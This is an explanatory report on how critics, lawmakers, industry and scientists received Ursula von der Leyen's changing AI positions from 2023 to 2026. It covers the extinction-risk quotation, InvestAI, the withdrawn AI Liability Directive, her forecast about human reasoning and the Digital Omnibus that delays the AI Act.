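# How Ursula von der Leyen's changing position on AI was received

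## The 2023 extinction warning and its first reception

Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, has been President of the European Commission since December 2019. In her September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she quoted a warning that AI could cause human extinction. From early 2025 she turned to AI investment and lighter rules, and in September 2026 she backed calls to slow the development of the most capable models. Each move drew complaints. Some critics objected to her policy at the time, and others objected that it had changed.

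### The institutions and the AI Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and helps enforce them, but its President cannot pass one. The Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. EU citizens elect the Parliament's members (MEPs) every five years, and the Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. When the Parliament and the Council want different texts, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues until they agree on one.

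MEPs sit by political family, not country. The largest group is von der Leyen's own, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Her majority in 2023 also relied on the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberals of Renew Europe. The Greens and The Left sit to their left, and several nationalist and Eurosceptic groups sit to their right.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, began as a Commission proposal in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices and put strict duties on high-risk systems, which are those used in areas such as hiring, credit or policing, where they can affect health, safety or basic rights. Makers of these systems would have to manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Most other software would face light duties or none.

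A model like the one behind ChatGPT fits badly into such a scheme because it has no single use to classify. Parliament and the Council therefore added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. Every developer of such a model must document it, and developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Negotiators were still arguing over these duties in September 2023.

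Warnings about extinction concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and have little to do with high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. A politician could postpone the duties for high-risk systems and still worry sincerely about extinction. Critics who call von der Leyen inconsistent therefore need to specify which part of the law they mean.

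Brando Benifei, an Italian in S&D, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian in Renew, steered the bill through Parliament as co-rapporteurs. Co-rapporteurs draft Parliament's amendments, seek a majority for them and then lead its side in the trilogues. MEPs debated the pair's report in June 2023, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Ukraine and food safety on MEPs' agenda* had announced, so both were well into negotiations when von der Leyen spoke.

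### The AI passage

The warning she quoted is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

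The Center deliberately kept the statement short, to make the worry easier to voice and to show experts how many others shared it. The brevity also made it vague, so a politician could quote it in support of almost any programme. The German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that the signatories had not specified what the danger was, how severe they thought it was, or who should deal with it.

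Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, responded to the warning before von der Leyen did. He reposted it and replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

Von der Leyen turned to AI after long passages on the economy, covering skills shortages, inflation and red tape. In these she promised the first proposals to cut companies' reporting duties by 25% and announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on competitiveness. On AI, she began with the benefits, including better healthcare, higher productivity and help with climate change. She then warned of the "very real threats", cited the extinction statement, and said AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. She concluded that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide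 this technology responsibly". She said Europe and its partners should lead on a global framework with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

The guardrails von der Leyen referred to were the AI Act, which she described as the world's first comprehensive "pro-innovation" AI law. She urged Parliament and the Council to adopt it as soon as possible but did not explain how it related to the risk of extinction. The Commission had drafted the Act around uses like hiring and policing, and she named no requirement in it that would keep a very capable model under human control.

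Under governance, she proposed a global panel modelled on the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Scientists, tech companies and independent experts would sit on it and report on AI's risks and benefits. She hoped this would allow a "fast and globally coordinated response", building on the Hiroshima Process, the talks on AI that the G7 countries had started that May. The IPCC is only a loose model for this, since it takes years over each assessment and its members are governments, whereas von der Leyen wanted a fast response and included companies. Digital Watch pointed out a few days later in *DW Weekly #128* (2023) that the idea was not new.

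Von der Leyen's proposals for guiding innovation were largely about computing power. She said Europe had three of the world's five most powerful supercomputers (it had two in the TOP500 ranking of June 2023) and announced that the EU would let AI start-ups train their models on its machines. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said this would cut training times from months or years to days or weeks, as Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. Von der Leyen also wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles before it came into force, and cited the voluntary rules that seven American tech companies had already accepted.

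In her 2023 speech, von der Leyen warned where AI models might lead and, a few minutes apart in the same passage, offered to help start-ups train more of them. She gave no sign of seeing a tension. Any comparison with the investment drive of 2025 should take into account that the speech already combined warning and promotion. She also wanted the AI Act passed quickly, called it a blueprint for the whole world, and did not offer to loosen it. If she later reversed herself, the reversal would lie more in her position on the Act than in her enthusiasm for the technology.

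### First reactions

Trade associations objected the same day. In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbies in Brussels for the digital industry, praised the plans to cut bureaucracy, the competitiveness check for new laws and the choice of Draghi. Her one complaint was "the pessimistic portrayal of AI", which she thought neglected what AI could do for the climate, cybersecurity and competitiveness. This was a little unfair, since von der Leyen had mentioned climate and productivity just before the warning.

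The German internet industry association, eco, was harsher. Its chair, Oliver Süme, said that von der Leyen had dwelt "too excessively" on potential dangers while Europe was already falling behind in developing AI (eco, 2023).

Both associations objected to the passage's tone, but neither argued that the extinction risk was false or small. Bonefeld-Dahl supported aligning AI governance internationally, and eco wanted the EU to finish its pending digital laws before the 2024 elections. Others in industry objected to the AI Act itself. In June, some of Europe's biggest companies had warned in an open letter that it would inhibit innovation, according to The Next Web's report on the speech, *EU president* (2023).

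Others suspected that the industry, or part of it, had influenced von der Leyen. Daniela Tafani, an Italian scholar, posted the whole AI passage to a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin under the title *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*. Her only comment was that it was a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it should control. She gave no argument, and one person's comment is weak evidence of the digital rights movement's position.

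The argument behind it was fairly common in 2023, though. The heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement, and critics argued that talk of a distant catastrophe makes their products sound powerful, draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Altman's conduct was consistent with this suspicion. He had often called for regulation, yet he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned rules. DW reported that he then partly took back the threat.

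Two facts count against the theory that industry had captured von der Leyen. Many of the signatories were academics with no company to protect, and the trade associations disliked the passage that supposedly showed industry's influence. If anyone had captured her, it was a handful of frontier laboratories, whose interests differed from those of the firms that DIGITALEUROPE and eco represented.

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP, had a more concrete complaint. In a press release headed *Breyer: Von der Leyen has simply not understood the digital age*, he attacked the plan to let tech companies help shape Europe's future in AI, which he thought typical of a Commission that had already endorsed "surveillance capitalism". He also accused von der Leyen of opening the door to biometric mass surveillance with the AI Act, but did not mention extinction.

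No MEP took up the sentence about extinction in a whole morning of speeches, according to the verbatim record (European Parliament, 2023). AI came up in passing. Manfred Weber, the EPP's leader, wanted Europe's best minds at the front of innovation in AI and cancer research, and his colleague Frances Fitzgerald welcomed the proposals for "leading the world in artificial intelligence". Alex Agius Saliba of S&D asked for work on the AI Act to be finished quickly. Tudorache did not speak, and Benifei gave AI one sentence, about putting it at the service of human beings, in a speech mostly about the EU budget and nationalism.

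The talk of survival that morning was about the climate. Philippe Lamberts, for the Greens, called respect for the planet's limits "a question of survival", and von der Leyen used the same word in her reply when she discussed the European Green Deal, her climate programme. She returned to AI only in half a sentence, on how to keep it "human centric". In the corridors, the MEPs interviewed for *Mixed response from MEPs after State of the EU speech* (Zsiros, 2023) also focused on other issues: migration, the cost of living, enlargement and Chinese electric cars.

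This silence is weak evidence of what MEPs thought, because backbenchers had about a minute each, inflation was hurting their voters, and an election was nine months away. The co-rapporteurs' earlier statements are better evidence of the views of the MEPs responsible for the bill. In an open letter in April 2023, Tudorache, Benifei and Voss (2023) called on laboratories working on "very powerful" AI to make their models safer and to keep control over how the technology evolved. Axel Voss was following the bill for the EPP, so negotiators from the three largest groups backed the letter.

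By July Benifei sounded less patient. In *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023), Vanham asked him whether he shared Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei said that existential risks "are there", and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them. Pressed further, he said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He saw the law as a response to problems like biometric surveillance, predictive policing and discrimination in hiring.

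Benifei accepted that the risk was real but thought that debating it would crowd out harms a legislature could act on at once. The AI Act is some evidence against this, since the final law covers hiring software as well as the largest models. His position also changed. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 account by a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, reports that he called loss of control a real threat that "we need to deal with".

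The quotation was an unexpected gain for AI safety advocates. One who circulated the passage was surprised that a speech of this kind gave so much attention to risk. The Center for AI Safety had wanted its sentence to make the subject respectable, and having a Commission President read it aloud in Strasbourg served that aim well. Advocates gained less on substance, because von der Leyen proposed no limit on training frontier models and the panel would only advise.

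Summaries differed in how much of the warning they included. The Italian news agency ANSA led with the global panel and included the extinction quotation. Parliament's press release, reproduced by the Norwegian website Europalov (2023), listed AI's benefits and the panel but did not mention extinction.

Seven weeks later, von der Leyen spoke at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she admitted that she did not know how close machines were to being able to reason, and said that some people predicted five years while others disagreed. She still wanted governments to "act fast".

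Nobody could yet accuse her of having changed her mind about AI. The material for that accusation came with three later episodes:

- February to May 2025: von der Leyen promoted AI investment at a summit in Paris, then claimed that AI would soon approach human reasoning.
- November 2025 to July 2026: the Commission proposed, and Parliament and Council passed, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.
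- September 2026: von der Leyen used her State of the Union address to back calls to slow frontier models.

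## The 2025 turn to investment and the claim about human reasoning

### The Paris summit and InvestAI

Governments met in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Von der Leyen was about two months into her second term, and Draghi had delivered the competitiveness report she had announced in 2023. In her address on 11 February, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was "focused on action". She wanted Europe to embrace "a way of life where AI is everywhere". She did not mention extinction or any other danger specific to very capable models.

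Von der Leyen defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and said that safety was in the interest of business. She also said "we have to cut red tape" and promised to do it. In 2023 she had pressed Parliament and the Council to pass the Act quickly and had offered companies no relief from it.

Her main announcement was InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Investors and companies in the European AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, and von der Leyen offered to add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. Each would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the "AI factories" the EU was already setting up. The EU budget would absorb some of the other investors' risk. According to the European Commission's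 *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the EU's initial share would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe. The new public money was therefore far less than €200 billion.

This was consistent with her earlier enthusiasm for computing power. In 2023 she had offered start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers. In Paris she made a larger offer and, unlike in 2023, did not accompany it with a warning.

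Researchers who stood to gain from a European AI programme were pleased. Four experts at the German research centre DFKI wrote in *AI Action Summit* that von der Leyen had sent a strong signal. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also welcomed the investment but thought it should not distract from the summit's failures. Its paper *The Paris Summit* pointed out that the final declaration contained no substantial safety commitments, even though an international panel of scientists had just finished a report on AI safety.

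The French government, which hosted the summit, wanted the same change of direction as von der Leyen. President Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to attack the EU's digital rules. Bortoletto (2025) wrote on the news site Eunews that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington".

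Safety researchers criticized the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio said that scientific evidence required leaders to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the opportunity, as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a "missed opportunity", Euronews (2025) reported. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, complained that the summit had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley. His institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

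These complaints were mostly about the summit, which France ran and where von der Leyen was one of many speakers, so they are only indirect evidence of what safety researchers thought of her. But a commentary in Tech Policy Press, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the change, arguing that speculation about extinction had always distracted people from the real and urgent risks of AI.

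Hardly anyone compared the Paris speech with the one from 2023. Critics who held the summit to an earlier standard chose the previous summits at Bletchley and in Seoul. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, for example, called Paris "a stark reversal from previous summits". DFRLab measured the EU against its reputation as the gold standard in AI rules. In May, Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warned that the EU's turn to deregulation could damage its credibility as a maker of international norms. These critics objected to inconsistency by the EU or between the summits, rather than in von der Leyen's own statements.

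### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On the day of the Paris speech, the Commission also adopted its 2025 work programme. An annex listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals the Commission intended to withdraw.

Von der Leyen's first Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act. The Act sets rules that companies must follow before any harm occurs, and the directive dealt with lawsuits by people who had been harmed. A person treated unfairly by an insurer's software must usually prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is very hard to do without knowing how the software works. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let them presume that the fault caused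 the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said some of the listed proposals had been stuck for years. He said Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they promised serious work on it.

Axel Voss, the directive's rapporteur, had begun consulting industry on it that same month. He called the decision to withdraw it a "strategic mistake" that would leave Europe with a "Wild West approach" to liability (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). He said the "sudden U-turn" happened because the Commission had caved in to industry lobbyists (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*).

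Voss was right that the Commission had made a "U-turn" on the directive. Only seven months earlier, in July 2024, it had sent Parliament and the Council an updated version that increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI. Voss's criticism was about that reversal and did not mention the extinction warning. The directive had little to do with the warning, since it dealt with compensation, which could not remedy extinction, and its defenders talked about insurance, welfare benefits and discrimination.

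Tiemo Wölken, a German S&D member, suspected American pressure. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that he noted the withdrawal came after von der Leyen had met Vance in Paris, and that he sued the Commission for failing to answer his requests for documents. The dates give his explanation little support, because the Commission adopted the programme on the summit's second day, which left little time for a conversation there to change it. They do not rule out earlier pressure.

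Another possible explanation is that the directive had too little political support. Sasdelli wrote in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that national diplomats had been indifferent to it from the start, although Poland, which then chaired the Council, wanted to continue. In Parliament's internal market committee, the EPP, Renew and the nationalist Patriots group all favoured rejection. The EPP is both Voss's group and von der Leyen's. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepted that American opposition may have played a part but concluded that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. The Commission was probably right that agreement was not close, but its complaint about slow progress was less fair because negotiators had suspended work on the directive until the AI Act was finished.

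Brando Benifei, who followed the directive for S&D, called the withdrawal a setback for Europe's strategic influence over AI governance. In April he and Voss warned in a joint letter that the withdrawal would weaken protection for people harmed by AI, according to MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025). This fits Benifei's position in 2023, when he wanted legislators to attend to harms that were already happening.

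The technology lobby welcomed the directive's withdrawal, arguing that the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for defective products, already covered AI. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, also asked the Commission to review its other digital plans.

Consumer and digital rights groups disputed the point about product liability. Agustín Reyna, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said in BEUC's *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025) that the Commission must not listen only to industry. On 7 April, BEUC and five other organisations, including Mozilla and Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, used CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) to describe gaps in the product liability rules. Under those rules, a victim can sue the maker of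 an AI system but not the bank or public office that used it, and cannot claim for discrimination. The organisations conceded that the Commission's proposal had been imperfect and asked for a new one under which victims would not have to prove fault.

They also argued that replacing 27 national liability laws with one was "simplification", the Commission's own word, and that the law would cost companies nothing before they put a product on the market because it applied only after harm. In Paris, von der Leyen had praised the AI Act for sparing companies 27 sets of rules, the same day her Commission gave up a liability law that would have done the same. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told IAPP that the loss was smaller than it looked, since national rules do not usually lead to massively different outcomes.

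The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July 2025 and completed it in October. By then digital rights groups saw it as part of a pattern, and EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) listed it among several worrying developments in the Commission's handling of AI. In October 2026, S&D asked for the directive to be reinstated.

### "Already next year"

In Paris, von der Leyen had said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In May, she adopted the forecast herself in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). When officials negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

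The speech was about budgeting. The EU fixes its budget for seven years at a time, and von der Leyen complained that 90% of the money was allocated in advance and less than 4% could be moved. She gave AI as her first example of a change that nobody had planned for, and storms and floods as her next. Her case for flexibility would hold even if the forecast were wrong, since a forecast that moves by 24 years in one budget period is a good reason not to commit money early. But she also proposed a European Competitiveness Fund that would invest in AI, among other technologies, so the claim also mattered to what she wanted to fund.

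The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) filed a freedom of information request asking the Commission what the claim was based on. After what the scientists later called a lengthy process, the Commission supplied its sources and the relevant quotations, Combs reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. The quotations came from three chief executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

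On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They worked in computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology. In the passage peberanek reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They described the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence", and said she undermined Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge by repeating them. They added that "baseless AI hype" was feeding a speculative bubble.

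The scientists asked her to retract the statement, evaluate companies' claims about their products carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence in future. They were worried partly about the Commission's own work. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* explained that the Commission regulates AI companies and also buys from them, so its staff need to be able to judge what those companies say.

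A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson told RTÉ, in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, adding that planning had to stay flexible. The reply fairly explained why von der Leyen had brought up AI at a budget conference, but it described her statement poorly, since she had given a date. The spokesperson did not withdraw the statement or defend the choice of sources.

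Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatures. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argued that such claims were already shaping policy. They quoted the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. They also objected to an "AI first" policy that encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions.

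They illustrated the resources all this uses with the Commission's in-house chatbot, at about €7 million over three years, and the strain that data centres put on electricity supplies. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The chatbot is a weak example because €7 million is very little next to the €20 billion fund for gigafactories. The fund is meant for training ever larger models, and the case for doing that depends much more on whether the executives are right.

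The ICCL also filed a complaint on 17 November with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The ICCL said that at least one link in a Commission reply to a request for documents had come from ChatGPT, and that the Commission had not disclosed this. The Commission responded that its staff always keep human oversight when they use AI, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

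### Was the claim wrong?

The scientists made two accusations at once: that von der Leyen had relied on bad evidence, and that her forecast was false.

On the evidence, they were right. Amodei, Huang and Altman all run companies whose value depends on people expecting rapid progress. That does not make their forecasts false, and the heads of AI laboratories see models before anyone else. But an official who relies on them should also seek a second opinion from someone without a financial stake, and the scientists' report on AI safety, published just before the Paris summit, could have provided one. Von der Leyen had better support for her position in 2023, because many academics as well as executives had backed the extinction statement.

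By saying "already next year", she may even have gone further than the executives. At the time of the Paris summit, Amodei was predicting human-level AI by 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030", Transformer reported, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it could arrive within five years.

Von der Leyen never defined "human reasoning" or said what would count as approaching it, so it is unclear how strong her claim was. Some of her critics overstated it. MLex summarized her as saying that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and the legal scholars Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan wrote in *European AI FOMO* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that in Paris she had "opined AI would soon achieve" it. She had said "approach" on both occasions, and in Paris she had attributed the expectation to others.

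Without a definition, nobody can settle whether the forecast for 2026 came true. Mathematicians warned against reading too much into AI's success in mathematics. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, as quoted by Mind Matters, cautioned that publicity for AI can "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks as metrics" for general reasoning. More than 2,300 people had endorsed the declaration by the time Leiden University (2026) reported on it. The declaration also said that developers have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, which was also the scientists' complaint about von der Leyen's sources. The warning about mathematical tasks is sound because a proof can be checked step by step, which gives a model a clear signal of success, whereas a new research idea may take months of experiments to judge. A model that is good at proofs may therefore be much worse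 at open-ended research.

The forecast is easier to defend if von der Leyen meant reasoning about hard, well-defined problems than if she meant everything that human researchers do. According to CADE, the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That lack of data gave them good reason to doubt the forecast and ask her for better evidence, but it did not show that the forecast was false.

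The safety advocates who were angry about Paris thought that von der Leyen and her fellow leaders took powerful AI too lightly, whereas the scientists who wrote in November thought that she believed too much of what companies said about its power. The scientists put "superintelligence" in quotation marks and, in the ICCL's press release, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, contrasted the hype with harms that citizens already face, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. Only weeks earlier, CyberScoop reported, Hinton and Bengio had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A retraction that satisfied the letter's signatories would have dismayed many of the people behind that statement.

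In February, Amodei used his forecast to argue that governments should pay more attention to risk, but in November the signatories classed his forecasts as marketing. Some critics regard the warnings about risk as marketing too. Combs noted that groups such as the ICCL had accused executives of spreading fear to draw countries into an AI race.

Combs was also one of the few to recall von der Leyen's earlier caution, noting that in 2023 she had called for companies to adopt a code of conduct as soon as possible. He mentioned this in her defence, though it could also have supported a charge that she had reversed her position. In 2023 she had said that AI was moving faster than even its developers expected, and concluded that the world needed guardrails. In May 2025 she said much the same about its speed, but concluded that the EU needed a more flexible budget. Safety advocates could accept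 her claim about AI's speed and ask what had happened to her call for guardrails, but the scientists could not make this argument because they rejected the claim itself.

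## How the delay of the AI Act was received

On 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists published their letter, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a bill that changes several laws at once, usually to reduce paperwork. A companion bill would loosen the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Many critics attacked the two bills together, and some of the angriest quotations from that week are about privacy. The campaign group noyb was describing the GDPR changes when it spoke of "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

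### What the omnibus changed

Makers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, had expected to comply from 2 August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council agreed on the text on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

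The Commission had wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than the dates above, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for MEPs (Niestadt, 2026). Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

The delay amounts to an exemption for some systems. According to *AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, a system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the duties unless its maker substantially changes it later. Companies therefore have a reason to release systems early.

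The Commission also wanted to scrap the duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it, and the duty to register products that are used in a high-risk area but that their companies decide are not high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept weaker versions of both. After a scandal over the chatbot Grok, they added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists further changes, including that AI in machinery now falls under machinery law and that companies may process sensitive personal data to look for bias in any AI system, if strictly necessary.

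The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping the duty to train staff, and between €68 million and €204 million would come from the delay. Since Parliament and the Council kept part of the training duty, the real saving is probably smaller. Niestadt noted that the Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact separately, because it considered the amendments technical.

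### The rules for general-purpose models

Your AI Reference pointed out that the delay did not change the core duties for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The omnibus also gives more power to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces those duties. When a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now generally supervises the product as well and can inspect the company's premises.

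The delay therefore does not contradict von der Leyen's 2023 remarks about the risk of extinction from AI, but it is hard to reconcile with her call in the same speech to adopt the Act quickly.

Raising the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", as industry asked, would have been harder to reconcile with the warning. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk, and so falls under the strictest duties, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. CCIA Europe called this threshold outdated and regretted that the Commission had not raised it, Euronews reported. With a higher threshold, fewer models would automatically have faced those duties.

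MEPs had already fought the Commission in the spring of 2025 over the duties of developers of these models. The Act describes the duties in general terms, so the AI Office asked independent experts to draft a code of practice explaining how to comply. In the third draft, published in March, the experts moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, to a list that developers "may choose" to assess. They kept loss of control over a model on the compulsory list.

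Benifei was the first to sign a letter of protest from people who had negotiated the law. Other signatories included Axel Voss of the EPP and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, that reinterpreting an agreed law through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic". Benifei suspected American pressure. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that Benifei called it "very naive" to think concessions would please the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough".

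Civil society groups sent Virkkunen a similar letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), which also objected that addressing child sexual abuse material had become voluntary. Both letters defended protection against harms that people already suffer, which is still Benifei's priority.

When experts finished the code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP in Renew, welcomed it on behalf of the parliamentary group that monitors the AI Act. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put considerable pressure on the drafters, and urged the Commission and national governments to resist any weakening of the rules, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

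### The case for more time

The best argument for the delay was that companies had no standards to follow. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and a harmonised standard sets out how an engineer can show that a system meets those requirements. The standards were late, and several governments had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" asked Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

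Poland, which chaired the Council before Denmark, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism in June 2025. In September, Draghi called the Act a "source of uncertainty" and backed a pause, as Nugent (2025) reported in *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. By November, Germany and France were jointly calling for some of the Act's duties to be postponed by a year.

In July the Commission denied that any pause was coming. On 22 September one of its directors, Yvo Volman, told MEPs that there would be no "overall moratorium" and that the idea was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). A week later Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, said she opposed stopping the clock. Less than two months after that, the Commission proposed postponing part of the Act. Volman's words were literally true because the delay was only partial,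 but MEPs who had taken them as a promise had reason to feel misled. This reversal is better documented than any between von der Leyen's 2023 speech and the omnibus.

Industry groups welcomed the postponement and asked for further changes. CCIA Europe thought the delay necessary and wanted fixed dates, which it got. Telecoms operators wanted a full year between the publication of the standards and the start of the duties. DIGITALEUROPE, which had complained about von der Leyen's pessimism in 2023, called the delay urgent but feared that Parliament and the Council would rush it through and leave the law's design unchanged. In a February statement, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked them to pass the postponement quickly and take more time over the rest. It said that makers of machinery and medical technology were struggling with requirements that overlapped with existing product safety law.

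Small businesses were less interested in changing the law. Niestadt reported that those that answered the Commission's consultation mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler ways to comply.

The missing standards justify a delay better than they justify the rest of the package. A company does not need a technical standard to train its staff or enter a product in a database. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a similar position, supporting the aim of fixing problems with the Act's application but opposing the Commission's plans for registration and training.

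### "We need deregulation"

The Commission calls its programme of cutting and merging rules "simplification", and its officials had explicitly denied that this meant deregulation. Von der Leyen made that denial harder to sustain when she told the Copenhagen Competitiveness Summit on 1 October 2025, "We all agree we need simplification, we need deregulation." She was talking about six earlier omnibuses, which Parliament and the Council had not yet passed. She discussed AI later in the speech, but only to urge companies to use it more.

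Journalists asked the Commission the following Monday whether its policy had changed. Deputy spokesperson Arianna Podestà said the focus had been on simplification. Asked whether simplification and deregulation meant the same thing, she replied that she was not "an expert in the English language", according to Euractiv's *Brussels backs down from 'no deregulation' pledge* (2025). She pointed to a speech von der Leyen gave two days after Copenhagen, in which von der Leyen promised to cut bureaucracy "not by tearing down our legislation".

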